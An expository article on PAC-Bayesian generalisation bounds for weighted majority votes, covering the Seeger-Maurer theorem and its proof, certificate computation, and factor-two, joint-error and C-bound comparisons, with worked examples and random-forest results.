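# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for weighted votes, and their extension to fairness and other quantities

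## What a PAC-Bayesian bound guarantees and how it is proved

PAC-Bayesian bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new ones. Such a bound uses a classifier's error rate on its training data to give an upper limit on its error rate on new data. The limit holds with a probability that the user chooses, and it rises as learning moves a set of weights further from the values fixed before any data arrived.

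The theory suits weighted votes particularly well. Many simple classifiers each give an answer, and the answer with the most total weight wins. Random forests and boosting, two of the most widely used machine learning methods, produce such votes. The weights add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the classifiers, and PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to such distributions.

### Samples, risks and the trouble with choosing

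A classifier h takes an input x, say a loan application, and returns a label. The learner has a sample S of n labelled examples. The standard assumption is that these examples come independently from one unknown distribution and that future examples will come from it too. All the results below depend on this assumption, so a guarantee computed from one bank's applicants does not apply to another bank's if the two populations differ.

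A loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the n examples in the sample. We can compute R̂(h) and want to know R(h).

For a single classifier that somebody wrote down before seeing the sample, this is easy. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, derives the standard result from Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least 1−δ,

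R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here δ is the failure probability the user is willing to accept. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.012. R(h) is a fixed number, so the randomness comes only from the sample. Someone who repeated the procedure on fresh samples would get a bound below R(h) at most one time in twenty.

This argument fails for learning, because a learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data. Suppose that a thousand classifiers guess by independent coin flips and the learner keeps whichever does best on ten examples. The chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%. In that case, the chosen classifier has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each of the thousand classifiers individually, but it does not cover a classifier chosen using the same sample.

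The classical fix is the union bound. If the bound for each classifier fails with probability at most δ, the probability that it fails for at least one of M classifiers is at most Mδ. Replacing ln(1/δ) by ln(M/δ) therefore gives a bound that holds for all M at once with probability at least 1 − δ, including the one the learner chooses. However, this gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many classifiers, as with any model that has real-valued parameters. The bound also includes the full ln M term even if the data hardly influenced the choice. Alquier describes PAC-Bayesian bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to any set of classifiers, finite or infinite. This generalisation requires a change in what the learner outputs.

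### Prior, posterior and two ways to use them

The learner outputs a probability distribution over hypotheses (candidate classifiers) rather than a single hypothesis. This distribution is learned from the data and is called the posterior, ρ. The prior, π, is a distribution over the same hypotheses that is fixed before seeing the data. In a weighted vote, the hypotheses are the voters. For example, with 1,000 decision stumps (decision trees with a single split), π might give each stump a weight of 1/1,000, and ρ would hold the learned weights.

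The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics but have broader meanings here. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that the prior is an auxiliary tool for deriving the bound and that nobody has to believe it. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. The posterior can be any distribution the learner computes, by any method, and the one that minimises the bound is typically not the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

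The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ),

with the sum running over all hypotheses, or an integral in its place for a continuous set. It is zero when ρ = π and infinite when ρ puts weight on something that π ruled out. If π is uniform over M voters and ρ is uniform over k of them, the divergence is ln(M/k). Putting all the weight on one voter out of 148 therefore costs about 5, while spreading it evenly over the better half costs ln 2, or 0.69, however many voters there are. Seldin reads the quantity as the amount of selection that the learner did on the strength of the sample.

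A posterior ρ can be used to predict in two natural ways. The randomised classifier, also called the Gibbs classifier, draws a fresh hypothesis from ρ for every input and returns that hypothesis's answer. Its true risk is the ρ-weighted average of the individual true risks, R(ρ) = Σ ρ(h)R(h), and its empirical risk R̂(ρ) is the same average of the empirical risks. The weighted vote, also called the majority vote, returns the label with the largest total weight under ρ, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. The theorem below applies to the randomised classifier.

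### The Seeger-Maurer theorem

The bound compares risks by means of the binary kl, which is the KL divergence between two coin flips with biases q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

**Theorem.** Fix a prior π before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors ρ at once,

kl( R̂(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Seldin credits the inequality to Matthias Seeger's 2002 work, while *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) credits a 2001 paper by John Langford and Seeger. The 2√n term comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013), which later papers cite with its original date, 2004.

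The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner may look at the data, compute the right-hand side for many posteriors and keep the one that gives the best value. The bound still holds for the chosen posterior, with no further correction.

### The proof

For each hypothesis h, let φ(h) = n · kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ), which is large when R̂(h) is far from R(h). The proof bounds the ρ-average of φ in three steps: a change of measure, Markov's inequality and a moment bound. E_ρ and E_π denote averages over hypotheses drawn from ρ and π, and E_S denotes the average over samples.

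**Change of measure.** For any function φ and any two distributions,

E_ρ[φ(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[ e^φ(h) ].

To prove this, we write φ(h) as the sum of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) and ln( e^φ(h) · π(h)/ρ(h) ) and average both terms under ρ. The first term averages to KL(ρ‖π) by definition. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second is at most the logarithm of the average of e^φ(h) · π(h)/ρ(h) under ρ. In that average ρ(h) cancels, which leaves the logarithm of the average of e^φ(h) under π.

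This step is deterministic and holds for every sample and every posterior. It is useful because it removes the posterior, which depends on the data in ways we cannot control, from the difficult term. That term becomes a single number, Z = E_π[e^φ(h)], which depends on the sample but is the same for every posterior.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so Z ≤ E_S[Z]/δ with probability at least 1−δ. This single event replaces the union bound over hypotheses. Because π is fixed before the sample is drawn, we can swap the order of averaging to get E_S[Z] = E_π[ E_S[e^φ(h)] ]. The inner average is over random samples for one fixed hypothesis, which makes it much easier to bound.

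**Maurer's moment bound.** For any fixed h,

E_S[ e^( n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ) ] ≤ 2√n.

Take the zero-one loss and let p = R(h), strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of exactly k errors in n examples is C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When there are k errors, the exponential equals (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two makes p drop out, and the expectation becomes

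Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

So the value is the same for every such classifier. Each term in the sum is a binomial probability and therefore at most 1, which gives a bound of n+1. Stirling's approximation to the factorial improves this to 2 + e^(1/(12n)) · √(πn/2), which is below 2√n once n ≥ 8. Direct calculation shows that the sum is also at most 2√n for n from 1 to 7, an observation that *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits to *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015). At n = 2, the sum is 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5, and 2√2 ≈ 2.83. For losses between 0 and 1, Maurer shows that replacing each loss by a coin flip with the same mean can only increase the expectation, so the same bound applies.

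**Putting the steps together.** The binary kl is convex, so the kl of the averages is at most the average of the kls. With probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ,

n · kl( R̂(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ E_ρ[φ(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ).

Dividing by n gives the theorem.

The moment bound can be improved only in its constant, 2, because Maurer also proves that the expectation is at least √n for zero-one losses. At n = 10,000 the bound is 200, the expression from Stirling's formula gives about 127, and the lower bound is 100. These differences hardly matter inside a logarithm and after division by n. Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step and concludes that removing the √n, if possible at all, would require a completely different approach.

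The same proof gives other bounds for other choices of φ. For example, if φ is a multiple of the difference R(h) − R̂(h), the proof uses Hoeffding's lemma instead of Maurer's. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* and Seldin both present a general theorem first and then the named bounds as special cases.

### From the inequality to a number

The theorem bounds kl( R̂(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ), but we want bounds on R(ρ) itself. Let q = R̂(ρ), and let ε be the theorem's bound. As p moves away from q in either direction, kl(q‖p) grows steadily from zero, so the values of p with kl(q‖p) ≤ ε form an interval around q. The ends of this interval are the lower and upper bounds on the true risk. Neither has a closed formula, but binary search finds both to any precision.

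With n = 10,000, an empirical risk of 0.10, KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000 ≈ 8.29, so the right-hand side of the theorem is 13.29/10,000 ≈ 0.00133. Inverting the kl gives an interval from about 0.085 to about 0.116. Both ends hold simultaneously with probability 95%, because they come from the same event. The upper end is the certificate, which is the numerical value of the bound on this sample. A certificate is vacuous if it is no better than the trivial value, which is 1 for an error rate.

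The lower bound matters little for error alone. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* that it is needed to bound a difference between two risks, such as the gap in error rates between two groups of people.

A simpler formula comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)². Substituting it into the theorem and solving for the true risk gives

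R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √( [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ).

In the example this is 0.10 + 0.026, or about 0.126. The square-root form is older than the kl form and goes back to David McAllester. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) has a version with slightly larger constants, where the term under the root is (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1). It gives 0.131 on the same numbers. Before Maurer, the kl form had ln(2n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator, which gives 0.119.

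The next table keeps n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.10, and varies only how far the posterior is from the prior.

| KL(ρ‖π) | Upper bound by inverting the kl | Upper bound by the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.154 |
| 500 | 0.221 | 0.259 |

Inversion always gives a bound at least as tight as the square-root bound, since Pinsker's inequality can only loosen it. The difference is greatest when the empirical risk is close to zero. With no training errors and KL(ρ‖π) = 5, inversion gives 0.0013 and the square root gives 0.026, about twenty times as much. This is because an error rate near zero varies far less from sample to sample than one near a half, which the binary kl takes into account but Pinsker's inequality does not. Seldin shows this with a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, which gives R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √(2R̂(ρ)ε)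 + 2ε, where ε is the right-hand side of the theorem. When R̂(ρ) is zero, only the 1/n term, 2ε, remains.

The KL term also favours spreading weight over voters that the data barely distinguish. Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,000 stumps, one with an empirical risk of 0.099 and a hundred others with 0.100. Putting all the weight on the best stump gives a KL term of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and a certificate of 0.116. Spreading the weight evenly over the hundred others gives a KL term of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and a certificate of 0.114, despite the slightly higher training error.

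For a single hypothesis chosen from a finite list, a direct inequality for one fixed classifier gives a tighter bound than the PAC-Bayesian theorem. It replaces ln(2√n/δ) with ln(1/δ), and Seldin notes that it combines with the union bound but not with the change of measure. For one voter out of 148, it gives a bound of about 0.112, compared with 0.116 from the theorem. The theorem is useful when the weight is spread across voters or the set of hypotheses is infinite.

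### Why the prior must not see the data

The proof uses the independence of the prior and the sample in one step, to exchange E_S and E_π. Without this independence, the moment bound no longer applies, because it holds for a fixed hypothesis and a random sample.

The bound can fail if the learner chooses the prior π after seeing the training sample. A classifier that memorises the sample and guesses on everything else has an empirical risk of 0. The learner could put all of π and ρ on this classifier, which would make KL(ρ‖π) = 0. The formula would then give an upper bound of 0.0008 on the error rate of a classifier that is wrong half the time on new examples.

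The voters must also be fixed before seeing the sample, because a prior over voters is a prior over those particular functions. Decision stumps with thresholds on a regular grid meet this requirement, but the trees of a random forest grown on all the data do not, because training produces them from the sample.

Sample splitting works around the restriction. The learner uses r of the examples to train voters, choose a prior, or both, and then computes the empirical risk and the bound on the other n − r. The voters and the prior are chosen without those remaining examples, so the theorem holds with n − r in place of n.

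Splitting the data helps only if it reduces the KL term enough. Suppose we use half of the 10,000 examples to learn a prior, the posterior has KL(ρ‖π) = 5, and the empirical risk is still 0.10. The certificate is then 0.123. If we instead chose the prior without seeing the data and used all 10,000 examples for the bound, the certificate would be lower only if the KL term were below about 17.6. At a KL term of 50, it would be 0.135.

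Seldin describes a less wasteful scheme for votes. Each voter trains on its own subset of r examples, chosen without regard to their content, and the learner computes that voter's risk on the other n − r examples. The subsets may overlap. The moment bound needs to hold only for one voter at a time, and each voter is independent of the examples held back from it, so the proof still works with 2√(n−r) as the moment bound. The same example can therefore help train some voters and test others, much as in cross-validation.

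### Algorithms that minimise their own certificate

Since the theorem holds for all posteriors, its right-hand side can serve as a training objective. In PAC-Bayesian work, a learning method that minimises its own bound during training is now called self-bounding. *Self bounding learning algorithms* (Freund, 2000), which dates from 1998, originally defined a self-bounding algorithm as one that outputs a hypothesis together with a reliable upper bound on its error.

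The kl form is awkward to minimise directly, because the true risk appears only implicitly. Seldin derives a relaxation with an extra parameter λ between 0 and 2:

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ)/(1−λ/2) + [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / ( nλ(1−λ/2) ).

The relaxed bound holds simultaneously for all ρ and all λ, so the learner may tune both on the data. For a fixed λ, the best posterior ρ(h) is proportional to π(h) · e^(−λnR̂(h)). For a fixed ρ, the best λ also has an explicit formula. Alternating between the two lowers the bound each round until it converges, though not always to the global minimum. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.15 and the relaxed bound is 0.118. The learner can then apply the exact inversion to the final posterior and report 0.116, because the theorem holds for every posterior.

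The explicit form shows that this objective concentrates weight on the few most accurate voters. With λ = 0.15 and n = 10,000, the exponent is −1,500 · R̂(h). A voter whose training error is 0.001 higher than the best voter's gets about a fifth of the best voter's weight. If the difference is 0.01, its weight is smaller than the best voter's by a factor of about three million. This is sensible for the randomised classifier, whose risk is the average risk of its hypotheses. But a vote can do better than its best member when the members make errors on different examples, and the objective does not encourage such differences.

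### Origins, and the classifier people actually use

The first results of this type appeared at successive meetings of the Conference on Computational Learning Theory, in Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997) and McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). In the 1999 journal version, McAllester described the aim as combining an informative prior, as in Bayesian methods, with a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. He also offered the theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension, the older measure of how rich a whole class of classifiers is. Seldin compares the VC approach to a buffet where customers pay at the door, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for the dishes they took.

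The guarantee has always covered the randomised classifier, which few people want to use. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should receive the same answer each time the software runs. In practice, people use the learned weights to take a weighted vote instead. In 2003, McAllester expected averaging over models to do even better than drawing one at random, but he left proving a better guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

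The theorem bounds R(ρ), which does not determine the risk of the vote. For example, if three equally weighted voters are each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs, then R(ρ) = 0.10 but the vote is never wrong, because the two correct voters always outweigh the mistaken one. If instead two of the three are wrong together on 15% of the inputs and nobody errs elsewhere, R(ρ) is again 0.10, but the vote is wrong 15% of the time. With the same KL term, the certificate is identical in both cases. The simplest known link is that the vote's risk is at most twice R(ρ), so the 0.116 in the worked example gives 0.232 for the vote.

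## Bounding a vote through the errors of its voters, singly and in pairs

A bound has to depend on how the voters' errors overlap if it is to distinguish a vote whose voters err on different examples from one whose voters err on the same ones. The classical bounds take this overlap into account to different degrees, but they all start from the same quantity.

For an example (x, y), let W(x, y) be the total weight of the voters that give a wrong label. Its average over new examples is R(ρ), the average voter risk. If the vote is wrong, some wrong label has at least as much weight as the right one, so W ≥ 1/2. The risk of the vote is therefore at most the probability that W ≥ 1/2. With two labels, the risk equals this probability except for ties. With more labels, the vote can be right even when W is well above 1/2. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the right digit wins with 30%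 of the weight (W = 0.7) if no other digit has more than 20%.

The running example has three voters of equal weight, each wrong on a different third of the inputs. On every input exactly one voter is wrong, so W is 1/3 everywhere and the vote is never wrong.

### At most twice the average voter risk

Markov's inequality, applied to W, gives P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2·E[W], so

R(vote) ≤ 2R(ρ).

This is the factor-two bound, also called the first-order bound. In the example it gives 2/3 for a vote that makes no mistakes.

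The bound needs its factor of two, because a vote can be wrong almost twice as often as its average voter. Suppose 51 of 100 equally weighted voters are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs and nobody is wrong elsewhere. The average voter risk is 0.051, the bound is 0.102, and the vote's actual risk is 0.10. Such cases are unusual. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (2006), Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues remark that in practice votes have rarely done worse than the randomised classifier and have often done much better. A later section covers a finer formula, whose worst case is the factor-two bound.

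The inequality is an oracle bound, meaning that it relates true quantities that nobody can observe. Doubling the upper limit on R(ρ) from the Seeger-Maurer theorem turns it into a certificate. For example, suppose that a learner picked the three voters out of 444 fixed in advance, with a uniform prior, so that KL(ρ‖π) = ln 148, or about 5. If n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the error rates on the sample equal the true ones, the factor-two certificate is 0.716.

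### Drawing several voters at once

The randomised classifier draws one voter. The binomial bound comes from drawing N voters independently and asking how often at least half of them are wrong. On an example with wrong weight W, the number of wrong voters among the N follows a binomial distribution, so this probability is

b_N = E[ Σ C(N,j) W^j (1−W)^(N−j) ], summed over j from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

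When W ≥ 1/2, there is a probability of at least 1/2 that at least half of the N draws are wrong. Every example on which the vote is wrong therefore contributes at least 1/2 to the average, so R(vote) ≤ 2b_N. With N = 1, this reduces to the factor-two bound. As N grows, the draws approximate the vote more closely, and examples on which W is clearly below 1/2 contribute almost nothing.

The cost appears in the penalty. The objects being sampled are now groups of N voters, and the divergence between the distributions over such groups is N·KL(ρ‖π). As Bastian and colleagues point out, the penalty grows linearly with N, so a larger N makes the oracle bound more accurate and the certificate harder to afford. In the three-voter example:

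| Voters drawn, N | Oracle bound 2b_N | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.580 |
| 11 | 0.244 | 0.324 |
| 51 | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| 501 | below 0.001 | 0.444 |

The best N depends on the data, so the learner has to either fix N beforehand or take a union bound over the values it tries, which loosens the result. The example is also unusually favourable to this method, because W is 1/3 on every input. On an input where W is 0.45, the vote is still right, but the majority of eleven draws is wrong 37% of the time, and the bound doubles that figure. If W is just below 1/2 on many inputs, the method needs a very large N.

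### The joint error of two voters

A cheaper way to register overlapping errors is to look at voters two at a time. The joint error J(ρ) is the probability that two voters drawn independently from the posterior are both wrong on the same new example. Some papers call it the tandem loss. On a fixed example each draw is wrong with probability W, and the draws are independent, so both are wrong with probability W². Averaging over examples gives

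J(ρ) = E[W²].

Since W ≥ 1/2 is the same event as W² ≥ 1/4, Markov's inequality applied to W² gives

R(vote) ≤ 4J(ρ).

This is the second-order or joint-error bound. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues introduced it for any number of labels in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), and first found it by comparing curves. The vote's error is at most a step function of W that jumps from 0 to 1 at W = 1/2. The factor-two bound uses the straight line 2W as an upper bound on that step, and the joint-error bound uses the parabola 4W². The parabola is lower than the line when W is below a half, so an example on which a tenth of the weight is wrong adds 0.04 to the joint-error bound and 0.2 to the factor-two bound. It is higher when W is above a half, so an example on which every voter is wrong adds 4 instead of 2.

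In the three-voter example, the two draws pick the same voter a third of the time, and that voter is wrong on a third of the inputs. Two different voters are never wrong together, so J(ρ) = 1/9 and the joint-error bound is 0.444. With M voters that are each wrong on a different 1/M of the inputs, the factor-two bound is 2/M and the joint-error bound is 4/M². If all voters are identical, J(ρ) equals R(ρ) and the joint-error bound is twice the factor-two bound.

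The step to a certificate uses the same theorem, with pairs of voters as the hypotheses. Two independent draws double the divergence, since the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the result is

kl( Ĵ(ρ) ‖ J(ρ) ) ≤ [ 2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

where Ĵ(ρ) is the joint error on the sample. For training, Masegosa and colleagues use the relaxed form of the theorem with the parameter λ, putting Ĵ(ρ) in place of R̂(ρ) and 2KL(ρ‖π) in place of KL(ρ‖π), and multiply the result by 4.

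In the example, exact inversion gives a certificate of 0.524, compared with 0.716 from the factor-two bound. The doubled KL term loosens the bound less than one might expect, because the joint error is never larger than the average voter risk and the binary kl gives narrower intervals around smaller rates.

### The C-bound

The joint-error bound uses the second moment of W but not its mean. A bound that uses both can also take account of the variance. Write V for the variance of W over examples, which is J(ρ) − R(ρ)². The Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality states that a random variable exceeds its mean by a or more with probability at most V/(V + a²). For W to reach 1/2 it has to exceed its mean by 1/2 − R(ρ), so when R(ρ) is below 1/2,

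R(vote) ≤ V / ( V + (1/2 − R(ρ))² ).

Lacasse and colleagues derived this inequality, now known as the C-bound. It is small when the voters are better than chance on average and their wrong weight W hardly varies between inputs. In the three-voter example, W never varies, so V is zero and the C-bound is 0, equal to the vote's risk. No bound that uses only the mean and variance of W can be tighter in general, because the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality is the best possible given only those two numbers.

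V is also the average covariance between the errors of two voters drawn from ρ, which explains how many weak voters can be accurate together. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted voters, each wrong on 40% of inputs independently of the others. The factor-two bound is 0.80 and the joint-error bound is 0.64. But V is 0.24/1,000, so the C-bound is 0.023, and it tends to zero as more such voters are added. The joint-error bound never falls below four times the squared voter risk, regardless of the number of voters.

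Lacasse and colleagues checked whether the C-bound follows the vote's risk in practice. They ran the boosting algorithm AdaBoost with decision stumps on eleven standard data sets, using half of each for training and half for testing. On the test halves, neither the average voter risk nor V showed a clear relation to the vote's error, but the C-bound computed from both was almost a linear function of that error.

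### Which bound is smallest

With two labels, the comparison comes down to the disagreement D(ρ), the probability that two voters drawn independently from the posterior give different answers. Two voters disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2W(1−W). Averaging gives D(ρ) = 2R(ρ) − 2J(ρ), or

J(ρ) = R(ρ) − D(ρ)/2.

The joint-error bound 4J(ρ) is thus at most 2R(ρ) exactly when R(ρ) ≤ D(ρ). The C-bound crosses the factor-two bound at the same place. Comparing V/(V + (1/2 − R(ρ))²) with 2R(ρ) and cancelling the positive factor 1 − 2R(ρ) leaves a comparison of J(ρ) with R(ρ)/2. For an average voter risk below 1/2, Bastian and colleagues give the complete order:

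- If R(ρ) ≤ D(ρ), the C-bound is at most the joint-error bound, which is at most the factor-two bound.
- If R(ρ) > D(ρ), the factor-two bound is the smallest and the joint-error bound the largest.

With three or more labels, two wrong voters can disagree with each other, so the condition has to be stated as J(ρ) ≤ R(ρ)/2.

In both of the votes that ended the previous section, three voters have an average risk of 0.10, so the factor-two bound is 0.20. When each voter is wrong on a different tenth of the inputs, the vote's real risk is 0. The disagreement is 0.133, the joint-error bound is 0.133 and the C-bound is 0.127. When two of the voters are wrong together on 15% of the inputs, the vote's real risk is 0.15. The disagreement falls to 0.067, the joint-error bound rises to 0.267 and the C-bound rises to 0.262. The pairwise bounds therefore distinguish the two cases, though in the second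 they are looser than the factor-two bound.

### Why the tightest bound gives poor certificates

These comparisons all use the true values of the quantities involved. The C-bound loses much of its advantage when a learner has to estimate it, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both uncertain.

The three-voter example shows how much this weakens the bound. The simplest certificate that Lacasse and colleagues propose combines an upper limit on the joint error with upper and lower limits on the average voter risk, splitting δ between them. At n = 10,000, the joint error is limited to at most 0.131 and the average voter risk to between 0.309 and 0.359. The true variance is zero, but these limits allow it to be as large as 0.131 − 0.309², or 0.036. They also allow the squared distance of the average voter risk from 1/2 to be as small as 0.020. The certificate is therefore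 0.036/(0.036 + 0.020), or 0.64, which is worse than the 0.524 from the joint error, even though the oracle bound is 0.

Part of that loss comes from assuming that each of the two estimates could independently be wrong in its worst direction. Lacasse and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that bounds the joint error and the joint success (the chance that both voters are right) together, using a KL divergence for three outcomes instead of two. This version gave much tighter limits on V. When they tested it with AdaBoost on the Mushroom data set (8,124 examples), its limits on the vote's risk were still not tight. After about eight rounds of boosting, all their certificates got worse while the true C-bound continued to fall.

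The reason lies in the denominator, which with two labels equals 1/4 − D(ρ)/2. Boosting tends to produce voters that disagree nearly half the time, so the denominator approaches zero and multiplies any slack in the estimate of V. Lacasse and colleagues also gave an argument that better estimation could not help much. Any upper limit B on the C-bound converts by algebra into an upper limit on the average voter risk,

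R(ρ) ≤ 1/2 − √( (1/4 − D(ρ)/2)(1 − B) ).

On the Mushroom dataset, their best certificate already implied an upper bound on the average voter risk about 0.5% below the one from the standard theorem. A much better certificate for the C-bound would therefore imply a much better PAC-Bayesian bound for the randomised classifier, which they thought unlikely. Third or higher moments of W would add information, but using the kth moment multiplies the KL term by k.

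The ratio is also hard to minimise over the weights. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* presents an algorithm, MinCq, that does so, but Masegosa and colleagues describe two restrictions on it. Every voter must be paired with one that always gives the opposite label, so the method works only for two labels. The total weight of each pair must also stay at the value set by the prior, so the learner can shift weight from a voter to its opposite but cannot reduce the weight of a pair that is close to guessing. Paul Viallard and colleagues later set out to minimise a PAC-Bayesian C-bound directly in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021).

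The joint error is much easier to handle. When all voters are tested on the same examples, Ĵ(ρ) is a quadratic function of the weights whose matrix is an average of outer products and so has no negative eigenvalues. The whole objective is then convex for a fixed λ. It may not be convex when different pairs of voters are tested on different examples, as in a random forest, and gradient descent is then guaranteed to find only a local minimum.

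### Removing the unknown denominator

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, found a form of the C-bound with no unknown quantity in the denominator. They subtract a constant μ < 1/2 from W before applying the second-order Markov inequality. If W ≥ 1/2, then (W − μ)² ≥ (1/2 − μ)², so

R(vote) ≤ E[(W − μ)²] / (1/2 − μ)² = [ J(ρ) − 2μR(ρ) + μ² ] / (1/2 − μ)².

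Setting μ = 0 gives the joint-error bound, and the best choice, μ = R(ρ) − V/(1/2 − R(ρ)), gives the C-bound. The C-bound is therefore the minimum of a family that contains the joint-error bound, so it is never the larger of the two. Because the learner knows μ, the bound no longer divides by an estimated quantity. The inequality holds for every μ at once, so the learner may tune μ on the data without loosening the bound.

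For a positive μ, the bound needs an upper limit on J(ρ) and a lower limit on R(ρ). In the three-voter example, the best μ given the estimates is 0.12, while the true optimum is 1/3. The resulting certificate is 0.497, compared with 0.644 for the older C-bound certificate and 0.524 for the joint error. The improvement over the joint error is small because most of the C-bound's advantage is still lost when J(ρ) and R(ρ) are estimated.

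Estimating J(ρ) and R(ρ) separately wastes some information, so Wu and colleagues also estimate the numerator as a whole. It equals the average of a single loss over pairs of voters: score each voter 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtract μ from both scores and multiply the results. This loss takes three values, some of which can be negative, so the binary kl no longer suits it. Here they use a new inequality based on Bennett's, which gives narrower limits when a loss has a small variance. For losses in a range of length b, and for a γ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1−δ and for all ρ,

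true average ≤ sample average + [ φ(γb)/(γb²) ] · variance + [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ] / (γn),

where φ(x) = eˣ − x − 1, and the averages and the variance are themselves averaged over ρ. For pairs of voters the KL term doubles, as before.

The learner does not know the variance, so it must also bound it from the same sample. The best γ also depends on the data, so the learner has to try a grid of values for γ and for a second parameter in the variance bound. Union bounds divide δ among these values, and this mattered in the experiments.

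### Random forests, 2020 and 2021

Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on random forests, using 17 data sets with between about 3,000 and 70,000 examples. They set aside 20% of each data set for testing and grew forests of 100 trees on the rest, training each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample misses about a third of the examples, and they measured the tree's risk on those. For a pair of trees, they could use only the examples that both missed, which is about a ninth of the data. They used a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

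The table below gives some of the average results with equal weights on all trees. The C-bound column uses the form of the bound in terms of the joint error.

| Data set | Test error of the vote | Factor-two certificate | Joint-error certificate | C-bound certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.040 | 0.187 | 0.172 | 0.208 |
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.359 | 0.517 |
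| Letter | 0.036 | 0.415 | 0.466 | 0.837 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.579 | 0.888 |
| Connect-4 | 0.171 | 0.627 | 0.693 | vacuous |

None of these figures is close to the measured error. The best certificate is about eleven times the test error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2.7 times on Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is high. The joint-error certificate was the smallest on five of the 17 data sets and the factor-two certificate on eleven. On Protein, the hardest set, all the certificates were vacuous.

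The joint-error bound was often looser than the bound from average voter risk, even where its oracle version was tighter, because pairs of trees had fewer held-out examples in common than each tree had alone. On Letter, twice the average voter risk on the held-out examples was 0.373 and four times the joint error was 0.360. But every tree had at least about 5,800 held-out examples, while some pairs shared only about 2,000, and the larger penalty for the smaller sample made the joint-error bound the looser of the two. Masegosa and colleagues therefore also trained each tree on half as many draws, which raised the share of the data held out from both trees in a pair from about a ninth to about a third. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, this lowered the joint-error certificate from 0.437 to 0.358, while the test error rose from 0.030 to 0.034. On MNIST, the trees became weaker and the certificate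 rose from 0.359 to 0.383.

The second experiment let each bound choose the weights. Here the difference was much larger, and it concerned the test error of the resulting vote:

| Data set | Equal weights | Weights that minimise the factor-two bound | Weights that minimise the joint-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 0.0013 | 0.0130 | 0.0012 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
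| Letter | 0.036 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Connect-4 | 0.171 | 0.281 | 0.171 |

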